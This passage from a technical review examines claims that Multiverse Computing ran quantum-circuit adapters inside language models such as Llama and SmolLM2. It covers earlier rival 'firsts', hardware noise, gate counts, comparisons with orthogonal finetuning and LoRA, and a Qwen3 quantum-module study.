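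Work by Origin Quantum, a Chinese company, is a much stronger challenge. In *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2025) added hybrid adapters to the query and value projections of two pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each adapter first reduces the activation to one number per qubit. These numbers set the angles of rotation gates, and trained gates then act on the qubits. Finally, the adapter combines the measured averages with the output of a small classical network.

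Kong and colleagues trained the adapters in simulation, then ran inference on Origin Wukong, a 72-qubit superconducting processor. More than a year before Multiverse's announcement, they described this as the first large language model inference on quantum hardware.

They also report perplexities measured on hardware, which Multiverse does not. On a dataset of psychological counselling conversations, the perplexity was 4.8350 with a simulated circuit and 4.8325 on the processor. An adapter made with LoRA, the classical method, scored 5.5785. The text generated on the processor also matched the reference answers more closely than the text from the simulation did.

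These hardware results need some caution. A real processor adds errors, so it should not normally do better than a simulation. On one mathematics test, accuracy rose from 93% in simulation to 100% on the processor, but all the published percentages for that test are consistent with only 30 questions, in which case the improvement would be two answers. Kong and colleagues suggest that quantum noise might make reasoning more robust, but such a small test cannot support that. Kong and colleagues also don't report the number of shots or the running time, while Multiverse's researchers report both.

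Press coverage caused further confusion, as it later did with Multiverse. The research paper describes using simulated circuits for training and the real Origin Wukong processor only for inference, but Global Times' *China’s homegrown superconducting quantum computer completes world’s first fine-tuning* (2025) reported that the processor had been used to fine-tune a model with at least a billion parameters.

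Multiverse's researchers cite both the IonQ and the Origin Quantum papers, yet they list execution on a real processor, "not simulation", as the first advance that distinguishes their work from earlier proposals. This does distinguish it from IonQ's work, but Origin Quantum also used a real processor.

Two other groups had also claimed firsts before May 2026. Kong, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation*, describe the first hybrid large language model for generating text, with up to 150 million parameters. In the larger version, 10-qubit circuits replace about 10% of the classical parameters. *Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware* (2025) reports the first training of generative hybrid language models on a real quantum processor. Both groups built new models for the purpose, whereas Multiverse modified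 an existing one.

Multiverse's earlier research does not establish who was first. The current version of the 2024 paper by Aizpurua and colleagues describes a hybrid model that correctly answered "What is 9 times 6?" with some of its gates running on an IBM Heron processor. But it also refers to a separate hardware study of the adapters, so the Heron result was probably not in the original 2024 version.

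Multiverse can reasonably claim the first published run of this kind of adapter inside Llama on an IBM processor. Origin Quantum's results from 2025 conflict with the broader claim that no one had previously run part of a widely used language model on quantum hardware during text generation.

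## Larger blocks and hardware noise

Larger blocks mix more entries of an activation and have more parameters, but they need longer circuits, which accumulate more errors. Multiverse's researchers studied both effects in simulations of SmolLM2, a model small enough to test in many versions.

The researchers used the compressed version of the model, which has a WikiText perplexity of 35.31 and 94.8 million parameters, down from 135 million. CompactifAI, Multiverse's compression method, rewrites each weight matrix as a chain of smaller arrays and discards the least important parts. The researchers froze the compressed model and placed an adapter in front of each of its 210 projections, seven in each of 30 layers.

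### Perplexity by block size

The researchers calculated these results without hardware errors or sampling errors:

| Block size | Qubits | Adapter parameters | Perplexity, true rotations | Perplexity, input-sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | – | none | 35.31 | 35.31 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 189,000 | 34.73 | 34.68 |
| 8 × 8 | 3 | 442,000 | 34.36 | 34.38 |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 948,000 | 33.91 | 34.01 |
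| 32 × 32 | 5 | 1.96 million | 33.34 | 33.50 |
| 64 × 64 | 6 | 3.98 million | 32.47 | 32.88 |
| 128 × 128 | 7 | 8.66 million | 31.47 | 32.14 |
| 256 × 256 | 8 | 20.8 million | 30.25 | 31.25 |
| 512 × 512 | 9 | 52.0 million | 28.83 | 30.42 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 10 | 110.0 million | 27.97 | 30.05 |
| Full size (384 to 896) | 9–10 | 39.8 million | 27.97 | 29.94 |

(The researchers label the nine-qubit row 384, but nine qubits hold 512 amplitudes, and the parameter count matches 512.)

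Perplexity fell with every increase in block size up to the full-size adapters, which rotate all the entries of a projection's input together. Blocks of 1,024 have almost three times as many parameters but gave no further improvement. The inputs have at most 896 entries, so the rest of each block acts on zeros.

The input-sign rule makes little difference for small blocks but raises perplexity by about two points at full size. Larger rotations probably change the signs of more entries, and the rule discards those changes.

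The full-size adapters bring the model back to

$$94.8 + 39.8 = 134.6 \text{ million parameters},$$

almost exactly its size before compression. At that size, the original SmolLM2 had a perplexity of 24.10, compared with 29.94 for the compressed model with adapters. The adapters therefore add back all the parameters that compression removed, but recover only about half of the loss in perplexity.

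### Random and identity matrices

The researchers also tested whether the improvement depends on training. They used a single adapter, in front of the up projection in layer 9, and replaced its trained rotation with other matrices. The results for random matrices are averages over three draws:

| Matrix in the adapter | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 35.21 |
| Trained rotation | 34.89 |
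| Identity | 35.27 |
| Random matrix, not orthogonal | 38.38 |
| Random unitary matrix | 38.93 |
| Random reordering of the entries | 41.59 |

Only the trained rotation helped. The random matrices made the model much worse because the frozen projection depends on each entry being in its usual place. A random unitary matrix at just one of 210 projections raised perplexity by about 10%.

Perplexity differences of less than about 0.1 in the table mean little, including the apparent advantage of the input-sign rule with 4 × 4 blocks. An identity matrix should leave the model unchanged, yet it scored 0.06 worse than no adapter, and the compressed model's perplexity is listed as 35.21, 35.29 and 35.31 in different tables. The trained rotation's gain of 0.32 is well above this variation.

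### The 83% recovery

The researchers' summary of their work includes an "83% recovery of compression-induced degradation". The number matches the fall in perplexity on LAMBADA, the test based on novels:

$$\frac{272.18 - 46.20}{272.18} = 83\%.$$

This is the reduction relative to the compressed model's perplexity. It is not the share of the damage that the adapters repaired, because even the original model had a perplexity of 25.42. The share of the gap that they closed is higher:

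$$\frac{272.18 - 46.20}{272.18 - 25.42} = 92\%.$$

Both percentages depend heavily on the choice of scale. The corresponding average probability of the correct words fell from 3.9% in the original model to 0.37% after compression, and the adapters raised it to 2.2%, recovering only about 50% of the loss.

LAMBADA also shows by far the largest recovery of the six benchmarks that the researchers used:

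| Benchmark | Original | Compressed | With full-size adapters | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 25.42 | 272.18 | 46.20 | 92% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 24.10 | 35.29 | 29.94 | 48% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 43.0% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 19% |
| BoolQ, accuracy | 43.0% | 48.7% | 51.8% | no loss |
| MMLU, accuracy | 23.0% | 22.9% | 23.3% | almost no loss |

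HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA asks factual questions. The adapters recovered a quarter or less of the loss from compression on both. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The compressed model happened to do better on it than the original, and the adapters improved the score further, which may be because BoolQ's training questions made up 1% of the training text. On MMLU, which has four options per question, all three versions scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

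The researchers also list six arithmetic questions, such as 7 × 6 and 22 − 14, that the model with 210 adapters answered correctly and the other two versions got wrong. They selected these questions because only the adapted model answered them correctly, so the list does not show how often it outperforms the others.

No quantum processor contributed to the 83% recovery of SmolLM2's compression loss. The full-size adapters need circuits of nine or ten qubits, which are far too long for today's hardware. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multiverse Computing Recovers 83% of Compression Loss With Quantum Blocks* reported that the researchers achieved the recovery "by integrating quantum processing units" and demonstrated it in Llama 3.1 8B on IBM's machine. The article combined the SmolLM2 result with a separate experiment on Llama.

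### Why larger blocks need so many gates

The main drawback of compiling a block exactly, known as exact synthesis, is the number of two-qubit gates it requires. These gates have higher error rates than single-qubit gates. Papers on synthesis usually report the number of CNOT gates, each of which takes one CZ gate on Heron.

The number grows quickly because the matrix does. Each additional qubit doubles both its height and its width, so it has four times as many entries. A general gate on $n$ qubits has $4^n - 1$ adjustable numbers, not counting an overall phase that no measurement can detect. One layer of single-qubit gates supplies three of these numbers per qubit, and each CNOT, with the single-qubit gates around it, adds at most four more. The circuit therefore needs at least

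$$\frac{4^n - 3n - 1}{4}$$

Exactly implementing a generic n-qubit unitary with CNOT and single-qubit gates takes at least (4^n − 3n − 1)/4 CNOT gates, rounded up. That is 3 gates for two qubits, 14 for three and 61 for four.

No known exact method reaches this limit beyond two qubits. Krol and Al-Ars (2024), in *Beyond Quantum Shannon*, split a large gate into four gates that each act on one fewer qubit, plus some connecting gates, and repeat this until only small gates are left. Their method needs 19 CNOTs for three qubits and 95 for four. The September 2026 review *From Bits to Qubits* still lists it as the best known result.

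Multiverse's blocks are easier than general gates because their entries are real. Pawlowski (2025), in *Real 3-qubit gate decompositions via triality*, proved that any real three-qubit rotation needs at most 14 CNOTs. The circuits that the researchers assumed in their noise simulations are much longer:

| Qubits | Lower limit for a general gate | Best exact method for a general gate | Known maximum for a real rotation | CZ gates in the noise simulation |
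|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 45 |
| 4 | 61 | 95 | – | 273 |

Part of the difference may come from loading the activation, if the researchers' counts include it. *Synthesis of Quantum Logic Circuits* gives an upper bound of $2^{n+1} - 2n$ CNOTs for loading any state of $n$ qubits, which is 10 for three qubits. Adding Pawlowski's 14 makes 24, about half of 45. The processor's layout probably accounts for some of the rest. In Heron's lattice, no three qubits are all neighbours of one another, so the compiler has to add gates whenever the two outer qubits of a group interact. A general-purpose compiler may also not take advantage of the entries being real.

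For three and four qubits, the researchers propose approximate compilation as the next step, in which a computer searches for a shorter circuit that comes close to the desired matrix. *Approaching the theoretical limit in quantum gate decomposition* (2021) reached high accuracy with 15 CNOTs for general three-qubit gates and 63 for four-qubit ones. Krol and Al-Ars point out that such searches can take several hours for a single five-qubit gate, but the adapter's trained blocks never change, so the researchers would compile each one only once. For three qubits, a search that keeps high accuracy would save little compared with Pawlowski's exact circuit. Going well below 14 CNOTs would generally make the block less accurate, though blocks close to the identity might lose little accuracy.

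### How errors build up

The researchers took typical error rates from ibm_basquecountry: 0.0245% for an SX gate, 0.178% for a CZ gate and about 0.68% for reading out a qubit. If a circuit has $s$ SX gates and $c$ CZ gates, the combined gate error is

$$\lambda = 1 - (1 - 0.000245)^s\,(1 - 0.00178)^c.$$

The two-qubit circuits that ran on the hardware have 12 SX and 3 CZ gates, so $\lambda$ is about 0.8%. The chance of misreading at least one of the two qubits is higher, at 1.4%.

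The simulation treats gate errors as depolarising noise, which pushes a state towards one where all readings are equally likely. As a rough model for a whole circuit, the probability $p_k$ of a reading becomes

$$p_k' = (1 - \lambda)\,p_k + \frac{\lambda}{2^n}.$$

This affects small entries most. In the worked example with the input $(1, 2, 2, 4)$, an error-free processor would return $(0.4, 2.2, 2, 4)$ under the input-sign rule. Applying the gate error and then the readout error gives about

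$$(0.52,\; 2.21,\; 2.02,\; 3.97).$$

The three larger entries change by about 1% or less, but the smallest grows by 30%. Its probability rises only from 0.0064 to 0.0107, but the entry is the square root of that probability, so it rises from 0.08 to about 0.103. More shots reduce sampling error but not this distortion, because the noise changes the probabilities themselves.

Longer circuits make it much worse. A three-qubit circuit with 188 SX and 45 CZ gates has a combined gate error of 11.9%. An entry that should be zero would then come out at

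$$\sqrt{0.119/8} = 0.12$$

of the group's length, about a third of the size of a typical entry in a group of eight.

### The collapse at three qubits

The researchers simulated this noise in SmolLM2 with adapters at all 210 projections and 1,024 shots per circuit:

| Qubits per block | Combined gate error | Readout error | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 34.68 | 45.50 |
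| 3 | 11.9% | 2.0% | 34.38 | 1,189 |
| 4 | 51.8% | 2.7% | 34.01 | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.4% | 33.50 | 49 million |
| 8 | almost 100% | 5.3% | 31.25 | 82 million |

Moving from two-qubit to three-qubit blocks would improve perplexity by 0.30 on a noiseless processor, but with noise the model becomes useless. This collapse, which the researchers call a "phase transition", can be explained by accumulated errors. The three-qubit circuit has about ten times as many gates, and each activation passes through many adapters in a row, so later adapters receive inputs that earlier ones have already distorted.

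The researchers attribute the limit to coherence time, but for three qubits the error that each gate adds is a larger problem. With the gate times from the previous hardware study, 45 CZ and 188 SX gates would take about 9 microseconds, or 5% of the shorter coherence time, even if they all ran one after another.

With these circuits, keeping the total CZ error at the two-qubit level would require the error per CZ gate to be about 11 times lower for three qubits and 68 times lower for four. For eight-qubit blocks, which use 91,000 CZ gates, it would have to be almost 23,000 times lower. Shorter circuits would reduce these factors, but a three-qubit circuit with 24 CZ gates would still require the error per gate to be six times lower.

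IBM's newer processors do not close this gap. In August 2026, IBM reported accurate results from circuits with more than 7,500 gates on its Nighthawk r2 processor, whose gates are about as reliable as Heron's. IBM is designing the next version, Nighthawk r3, to run 10,000 operations accurately (IBM, 2026). IBM's gate counts are for estimating observables, which is easier in one respect than the adapter's task. Observables are averages that may depend on only some of the gates, whereas the adapter needs the probability of every possible reading.

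Multiverse has also tried a design that does not rotate the whole activation. In his June 2026 slides, Aizpurua Altuna describes ongoing work to replace an entire transformer block with a quantum neural network and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and expands it again. The starting perplexity was 35.31, the same as for the compressed SmolLM2. Removing the block raised it to 41.8, and adding the replacement lowered it to 37.6.

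### Two results for two-qubit noise

The simulated perplexity of 45.50 for two-qubit blocks conflicts with the 34.92 that the same researchers report in their description of the noise simulation, for what appears to be the same setup (4 × 4 blocks at all 210 projections). They also describe the increase from the noiseless 34.68 to 34.92 as 0.02, but it is 0.24.

The discrepancy matters because the adapters improve the compressed model by only 0.63 without noise. An increase of 0.02 would be negligible, but an increase of 0.24 would erase 38% of that gain. At 45.50, the model would be much worse than with no adapters.

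The number of shots may explain part of the conflict. The table uses 1,024 shots, but the researchers give no number for the 34.92 result. In their earlier test with adapters in 9 layers, sampling error raised perplexity by 0.78 at 1,024 shots, 0.05 at 8,192 and 0.02 at 16,384. If the table's increase of 10.82 shrank in the same proportions, perplexity would be about 35.4 at 8,192 shots and 35.0 at 16,384. By this estimate, two-qubit adapters at every projection would bring no benefit at the 8,192 shots used on the hardware.

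The estimate is rough. The true values could be higher, because more shots do not reduce gate and readout errors. They could also be lower, because large errors seem to do disproportionate damage and would shrink first. Repeating both simulations with the same number of shots could resolve the question.

The researchers checked their simulator against FakeFez, a noise model from IBM. The two produced activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, or an angle of about 3 degrees. This suggests that the simulator handles noise much as IBM's model does, but it does not show which perplexity is correct or how closely either model matches the real processor.

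### Noise in the Llama adapter

In Llama, which has a single adapter, the same noise model raised perplexity only from 8.752 to 8.759, erasing about 6% of the adapter's improvement. Noise is much less of a problem here because it enters at only one projection, and most of the activation bypasses that projection on its way to the next layer.

The simulation may still underestimate the hardware's noise. It uses median error rates, but a packed circuit occupies 128 of the 156 qubits, so many of them must have above-median error rates. Gates on neighbouring pairs can also disturb each other when they run at the same time, and a model that adds noise gate by gate does not capture this effect.

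The result for one adapter is also weak evidence of how noise would affect the Llama version with 192. Noise increased perplexity by 0.08% with one adapter. If each of the 192 adapters increased perplexity by the same percentage, the total increase would be about 17%, about three times the 5.45% improvement that this version achieved without noise. Perplexity would rise to about 9.8, compared with 8.877 for the unmodified model.

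If the increase in perplexity were spread evenly over the 210 adapters, the SmolLM2 result of 34.92 would mean an increase of about 0.003% per adapter, and the result of 45.50 would mean about 0.13%. The Llama figure is closer to 0.13%, although the models differ and the number of shots may too. The researchers' table includes no noise simulation for the 192-adapter version of Llama, so its lower perplexity applies only to error-free circuits.

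## Whether the gain needs a quantum processor

The improvement in Llama's perplexity does not need a quantum processor. The researchers both trained the adapter and calculated the 1.4% gain on classical computers. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that their two-qubit circuits are "classically simulable" and describe the hardware run as a demonstration of feasibility, not of computational advantage.

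Aizpurua and colleagues compare their adapter to a 2001 experiment in which Lieven Vandersypen and colleagues factored the number 15 with nuclear magnetic resonance. The arithmetic was trivial, but the experiment showed that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring, could run on physical hardware. The comparison is generous to the adapter because physicists in 2001 already had theoretical reasons to expect Shor's algorithm to beat every known classical method on large numbers, but Aizpurua and colleagues cite no comparable result for their adapter.

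Quantum circuits become hard to simulate when they entangle many qubits. A general state of 128 qubits has $2^{128}$ amplitudes, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, far more than any computer can store. The packed circuits use 128 qubits as 64 pairs and never entangle one pair with another, so 64 × 4 = 256 amplitudes describe the whole state.

### The price of 16 multiplications

For one group of four entries, the processor replaces 16 multiplications with 12 SX and 3 CZ gates, applied in each of 8,192 shots. That makes 122,880 gate operations and 16,384 measured bits.

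A single processor core that does a billion multiplications per second would need about 16 microseconds to apply all 1,024 blocks to a token. The first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds on the quantum hardware, about 11 million times as long.

Most of that time was overhead, which better engineering could reduce. But the gates alone take about half a microsecond per shot, or 4 milliseconds for 8,192 shots of a packed circuit. The same core would finish the 1,024 multiplications for those 64 groups in about one microsecond. Even without waiting, measurement or classical preparation, the quantum processor would be about 4,000 times slower.

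It would also be less accurate. Sampling leaves a typical error of about 1% of a group's length. Reducing that to 0.1% would take 750,000 shots per circuit, and hardware errors would remain. With a 250-microsecond wait between shots, the waiting alone would take just over three minutes per circuit.

### Orthogonal finetuning

Aizpurua and colleagues introduce the adapter as a "new class of linear modules". The input-sign rule makes it nonlinear, and most of the design already existed for ordinary computers. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* used it in 2023 to adapt Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The method freezes the original weights, trains small rotation matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, and keeps them orthogonal with the Cayley transform:

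$$R = (I + S)(I - S)^{-1}.$$

Here $S$ is skew-symmetric. Setting $S = -K/2$ gives exactly the formula for Multiverse's blocks.

The 2023 method rotated the frozen weight matrix at every training step, which is slow for large models. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) instead rotates the activation before it enters the frozen projection. This is mathematically equivalent, but it multiplies a matrix by a vector rather than by another matrix. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model similar in size to Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced memory use by a factor of three.

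This second version puts the rotation in the same place as the Multiverse adapter. With blocks of four entries, the two methods would each have 6,144 parameters and would differ only in how they treat signs. Aizpurua and colleagues cite neither paper.

### What the input-sign rule costs

Engineers can merge the rotations from orthogonal finetuning into the frozen weights, so the finished model runs at its original speed. For Llama's value projection, this one-time merge would take about 16.8 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the arithmetic for a single token.

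The input-sign rule prevents this merge, but it allows a quantum processor to be used without measuring the output signs. A classical computer calculates those signs anyway, so this is not a reason to use the rule on one.

It could still be worthwhile if it improved the model, but in the tests on SmolLM2 it made almost no difference with 4 × 4 blocks and clearly raised perplexity with full-size rotations. (Merging is less attractive in that model, because the merged matrices would lose their compressed form.)

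The researchers report no Llama run with plain 4 × 4 rotations, so the perplexity of a mergeable version is unknown. They did test one mergeable adapter in Llama, the unconstrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which improved perplexity by 3.29%, the best result for a single projection. After merging, it would add no parameters or running time.

### The missing LoRA run

Aizpurua and colleagues call their result "an implicitly favourable comparison to LoRA", but they did not train a LoRA adapter. They argue that an unconstrained matrix can do everything a LoRA adapter can do at the same projection. The small adapter achieves 43% of the unconstrained matrix's improvement (they say "roughly half") with about 2,730 times fewer parameters.

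The premise is sound. LoRA changes the projection from $W_V$ to $W_V + BA$. If the rows of $W_V$ are linearly independent, there is a matrix $W_V^{+}$ with $W_V W_V^{+} = I$, and so

$$W_V\,(I + W_V^{+} B A) = W_V + BA.$$

The matrix in brackets is one that the unconstrained adapter could learn.

The same reasoning shows that the figure of 2,730 is too high. Once merged, the unconstrained matrix changes only the 4.2 million weights of the value projection, so most of its 16.8 million parameters are redundant. Training the value projection's weights directly would allow the same changes with 683 times as many parameters as the small adapter.

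The larger problem is that a limit on what LoRA can achieve at any size does not show how well a small LoRA adapter would perform. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) gives a parameter formula by which the smallest LoRA adapter for this projection, with $r = 1$, has 5,120 parameters, about 17% fewer than the Multiverse adapter. That LoRA adapter might achieve a tenth of the 3.29% improvement or nearly all of it.

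The two methods spend their parameters differently. LoRA with $r = 1$ computes

$$v = W_V x + b\,(a \cdot x),$$

so it adds the same vector $b$ to every token's value vector, in an amount that depends on the token. The rotations make small changes throughout the activation. If the gain came mainly from one general shift towards encyclopedic prose, a single direction might capture much of it. If it came from many unrelated corrections, the rotations should do better.

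*Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* gives some evidence in favour of rotations over LoRA on Llama 2 7B. Rotations reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.14 with 17.65 million parameters, and LoRA reached 6.63 with 39.98 million. However, when the frozen weights were stored with only four bits each, the rotations' lead shrank to 5.60 against 5.74. Less precise weights should not improve LoRA's perplexity, so its first run may have been poorly tuned. These rotations also used blocks of 32 entries, which would need five-qubit circuits, and had no input-sign rule.

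*Q-RUN* (2025) directly compares a classical network inspired by quantum circuits with LoRA and the related method DoRA on the language model Mistral-7B. It reports that the network achieves a better trade-off between performance and parameter count. For the Llama adapter, the equivalent test would be to train LoRA with $r = 1$ on the same projection, text and loss.

Aizpurua and colleagues make a similar argument about orthogonality itself. They write that rotations achieve perplexity comparable to unconstrained blocks with about half the parameters. Their example is 31.25 against 28.83, a difference of 8%. Comparing versions of SmolLM2 with similar numbers of parameters is more informative:

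| Adapter parameters | Unconstrained blocks | True rotations | Rotations with the input-sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 33.79 | 33.91 | 34.01 |
| About 2 million | 33.25 | 33.34 | 33.50 |
| About 4 million | 32.47 | 32.47 | 32.88 |
| 8.1–8.7 million | 31.37 | 31.47 | 32.14 |

In each row, the rotations use blocks twice as large as the unconstrained versions do. With the same number of parameters, true rotations do about as well as unconstrained blocks, and the version that can run on quantum hardware does worst.

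### A quantum module in place of transformer blocks

In November 2026, Amoussou and colleagues at Multiverse published a study in which they replaced up to 16 consecutive transformer blocks in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a single quantum module of 145,281 parameters. They included the classical controls that the Llama paper lacks, and they do not claim a quantum advantage.

The module is quite different from the Llama adapter. An activation in Qwen3 has 2,048 entries, which the module processes in these steps:

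1. A classical "mixer" combines all the entries, using a fixed matrix and two sets of trained scaling factors. A smooth function then limits each result to between −1 and 1.
2. The module divides the results into 32 groups of 64 and sends each group to its own eight-qubit circuit.
3. Each circuit has four layers. In every layer, 16 of the 64 numbers set the angles of rotation gates, two per qubit. Trained rotations follow, and then trained gates that entangle neighbouring qubits.
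4. The processor estimates 64 observables per circuit. Each is an average between −1 and 1, so negative values survive the measurement and the module needs no input-sign rule.
5. A trained classical matrix, the readout, turns the 64 averages into 64 outputs.
6. A second mixer combines the outputs of all 32 circuits, and the model adds the scaled result to the activation.

The readout contains 131,072 parameters, or 90% of the total. The trained rotations and entangling gates have only 1,920.

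The researchers trained the module on classical computers, first to imitate the missing blocks and then to predict the next token. With eight blocks replaced, the model lost about 5 billion parameters, or 16.3% of its total, and had almost the same perplexity as the original:

| Replacement for eight blocks | Trained parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 8.672 | 14.305 |
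| Blocks deleted, nothing added | 0 | 9.659 | 15.459 |
| Mixers only | 8,193 | 8.837 | 14.543 |
| Quantum module | 145,281 | 8.748 | 14.310 |
| Classical neural network | 142,537 | 8.562 | 14.238 |

(These perplexities are per token, so they are not comparable with the Llama figures.)

Deleting the eight blocks did little damage because the researchers chose a part of the model with a lot of redundancy. The mixers alone achieved 90% of the quantum module's improvement over deletion on WikiText-2 and 80% on C4. An ordinary neural network of about the same size did better than the quantum module on both datasets.

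With 16 blocks replaced, the quantum module's perplexity rose to 9.918, 14% above the original model's. The module processes each token separately, so replacing a block removes a step in which tokens exchange information through attention. Amoussou and colleagues consider this the module's main limitation.

### The November hardware run

The researchers ran the trained circuits on ibm_basquecountry, the same processor as in the Llama experiment. They packed 14 eight-qubit circuits onto 112 qubits, so each token needed three packed circuits, which took about 1.5 minutes each. With the version that had eight blocks replaced, they generated 15 tokens for each of two prompts and repeated one of the prompts.

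The hardware version chose the same most likely token as the original Qwen3 at all 15 positions for one prompt and at 13 of 15 for the other. The noiseless simulation matched the original equally often. When the researchers substituted the circuits' inputs for their outputs, the matches fell to 1 and 0, so the trained module depended on its circuits.

The measured averages were off by about 0.05, roughly six times the error expected from sampling. A detailed simulation based on the processor's calibration data predicted an error of only 0.015. The simulation of the Llama adapter's noise also relies on the processor's reported error rates, so it could underestimate the error too. But the adapter's circuits are much shorter, with 3 two-qubit gates instead of 28, so its simulation may be more accurate.

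A simpler noise model made the eight-block version's perplexity 6.4% worse, leaving it only 1.4% better than with the blocks deleted. That model assumed errors about half as large as the measured ones, so on real hardware the quantum module might do no better than deleting the blocks. The matching tokens are a more encouraging sign.

### Frozen and unentangled circuits

To find out what the circuits contribute, Amoussou and colleagues replaced a single block that the model depends on heavily, the second of its 48. They then changed one part of the module at a time and trained the rest:

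| Replacement for the second block | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.672 | 14.305 |
| Block deleted, nothing added | 11.941 | 18.706 |
| Mixers only | 12.050 | 17.091 |
| Full quantum module | 9.230 | 15.001 |
| Circuits frozen at random angles | 9.077 | 14.449 |
| Circuits frozen at their initial values | 9.039 | 14.389 |
| Circuits without entanglement | 8.994 | 14.369 |
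| Classical neural network | 8.972 | 14.351 |

Here the mixers alone were not enough, because removing the circuits and readout made the model much worse. But the circuits did not have to be trained or entangled. All three simplified versions did better than the full module.

Without entanglement, each circuit is eight separate qubits, and a classical computer can calculate its outputs directly as combinations of sines and cosines. Frozen circuits work because they still turn the inputs into varied nonlinear functions, which the trained readout can combine in useful ways. Amoussou and colleagues do not explain why training the circuits made the results worse. Perhaps the extra parameters made the module harder to train.

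The results in the table come from one training run each. The researchers repeated the version without entanglement once, and it again had the lower perplexity on WikiText-2, 9.002 against 9.309. They trained the full module and the classical network three times each. The classical network had lower perplexity in every run on all three text collections, by 2.9% to 6.7%.

### What carries over to Llama

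The result for frozen circuits does not apply to the Llama adapter. The Qwen3 module has a large trained readout after its circuits, but the only trained parts of the Llama adapter are its rotations, which are followed by a frozen projection. Random rotations made SmolLM2 about 10% worse, so training the rotations matters in that design.

The Llama adapter has no equivalent test for entanglement. Such a test could restrict each block to separate rotations of its two qubits, leaving two parameters per block and 2,048 in total. The researchers did measure how strongly the trained blocks entangle their qubits and found a median of about 21% of a CNOT gate's strength, with no block close to zero. This does not show that entanglement helps the model. Even if entanglement does help, a classical computer can apply an entangling 4 × 4 block with the same 16 multiplications as any other 4 × 4 block.

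The Qwen3 study shows that a small gain in perplexity means little without a comparison to a classical module trained on the same text. Replacing one of Qwen3's redundant blocks with the mixers alone, which had only 8,193 parameters and no quantum circuit, improved WikiText-2 perplexity by 4.1% over the original model. Amoussou and colleagues attribute such gains partly to extra training that the original model did not receive. The unmodified Llama did not receive extra training either.

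### Quasar 1.1

Multiverse Computing has already used text from a Qwen3 hybrid to train a product. In September 2026 it released Quasar 1.1 438B, a coding model made by compressing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Compression reduced the number of experts, the specialised subnetworks in each layer, from 256 to 148. The company then retrained the model, partly on the hybrid's text, to repair the damage from compression.

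The company does not say how much of this text there was, but the part generated on quantum hardware was probably small. If the hybrid was similar to the eight-block version in the November study, each token would take about 4.5 minutes on the processor. At that rate, it would produce about 320 tokens a day and fewer than 10,000 in a month of uninterrupted use, about the length of a long magazine article. The company also used a noise model on classical computers, which could generate text much faster.

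Multiverse reports that Quasar 1.1 improved by 4% to 6% on three benchmarks, but the company also broadened the rest of the retraining data. It does not report training a version without the quantum-generated text, or one with text from the unmodified Qwen3 instead. The November module with eight blocks replaced had the same most likely next token as the original Qwen3 84% of the time on C4, so the two models would probably have produced similar training data.

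## The argument that larger circuits would save parameters

The two-qubit circuits in the Llama adapter save no parameters, because a classical computer describes each block with the same six numbers. Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger circuits to save a great many. Their argument has four steps:

1. Larger blocks improve the model. In SmolLM2, perplexity fell from 34.68 with two-qubit blocks to 29.94 with full-size ones.
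2. Large rotations need many parameters. Ten qubits hold 1,024 amplitudes, and a general rotation of 1,024 entries has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 parameters.
3. A quantum circuit acts on the same 1,024 amplitudes with far fewer. With one trained angle per qubit in each of 200 layers, it has 10 × 200 = 2,000.
4. Quantum hardware could therefore supply large rotations at a small cost in parameters.

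The researchers accept that classical computers can apply any of these rotations. They claim only that the circuit is a "compressed parameterisation", which would save memory. They expect the benefit to be greater in Llama, where many more pairs of entries could interact.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if a circuit with 2,000 parameters improves the model about as much as a rotation with 523,776. The researchers did not train such a circuit.

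### What 2,000 angles can reach

The rotations of a vector with 1,024 entries form a space with 523,776 dimensions. Circuits with 2,000 angles cover a surface with at most 2,000 dimensions, about 0.4% of that number. Like a curve in a room, this surface misses almost every point in the space, though it may pass close to a chosen one.

Training the two-qubit gates as well would not change this much. A real two-qubit gate has six parameters. Wherever two gates share a qubit, one parameter is redundant, because a rotation of that qubit could belong to either gate. A circuit of $R$ gates on $n$ qubits therefore has at most

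$$6R - (2R - n) = 4R + n$$

independent parameters. Haferkamp, Faist and colleagues (2021), in *Linear growth of quantum circuit complexity*, derive the corresponding limit for complex gates, $9R + 3n$, in the same way.

In a brickwork circuit, the two-qubit gates join neighbouring qubits and shift by one position from layer to layer, like bricks in a wall. A circuit with ten qubits and 200 layers has 900 gates and at most 3,610 parameters. To produce every possible rotation, it would need about 131,000 gates in 29,000 layers, and it would then have as many parameters as the Cayley transform.

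Allowing a small error does not, in general, make much shorter circuits possible. *One Gate at a Time* (2026) proves that even with a fixed error allowed, the shortest circuit that approximates a random one grows almost in proportion to the random circuit's length. *Quantum simulation of time-dependent Hamiltonians and the convenient illusion of Hilbert space* (2011) similarly shows that the states a quantum system can reach in a reasonable time fill an exponentially small part of its state space. Trained rotations are not random, however, so a short circuit might still approximate the useful ones.

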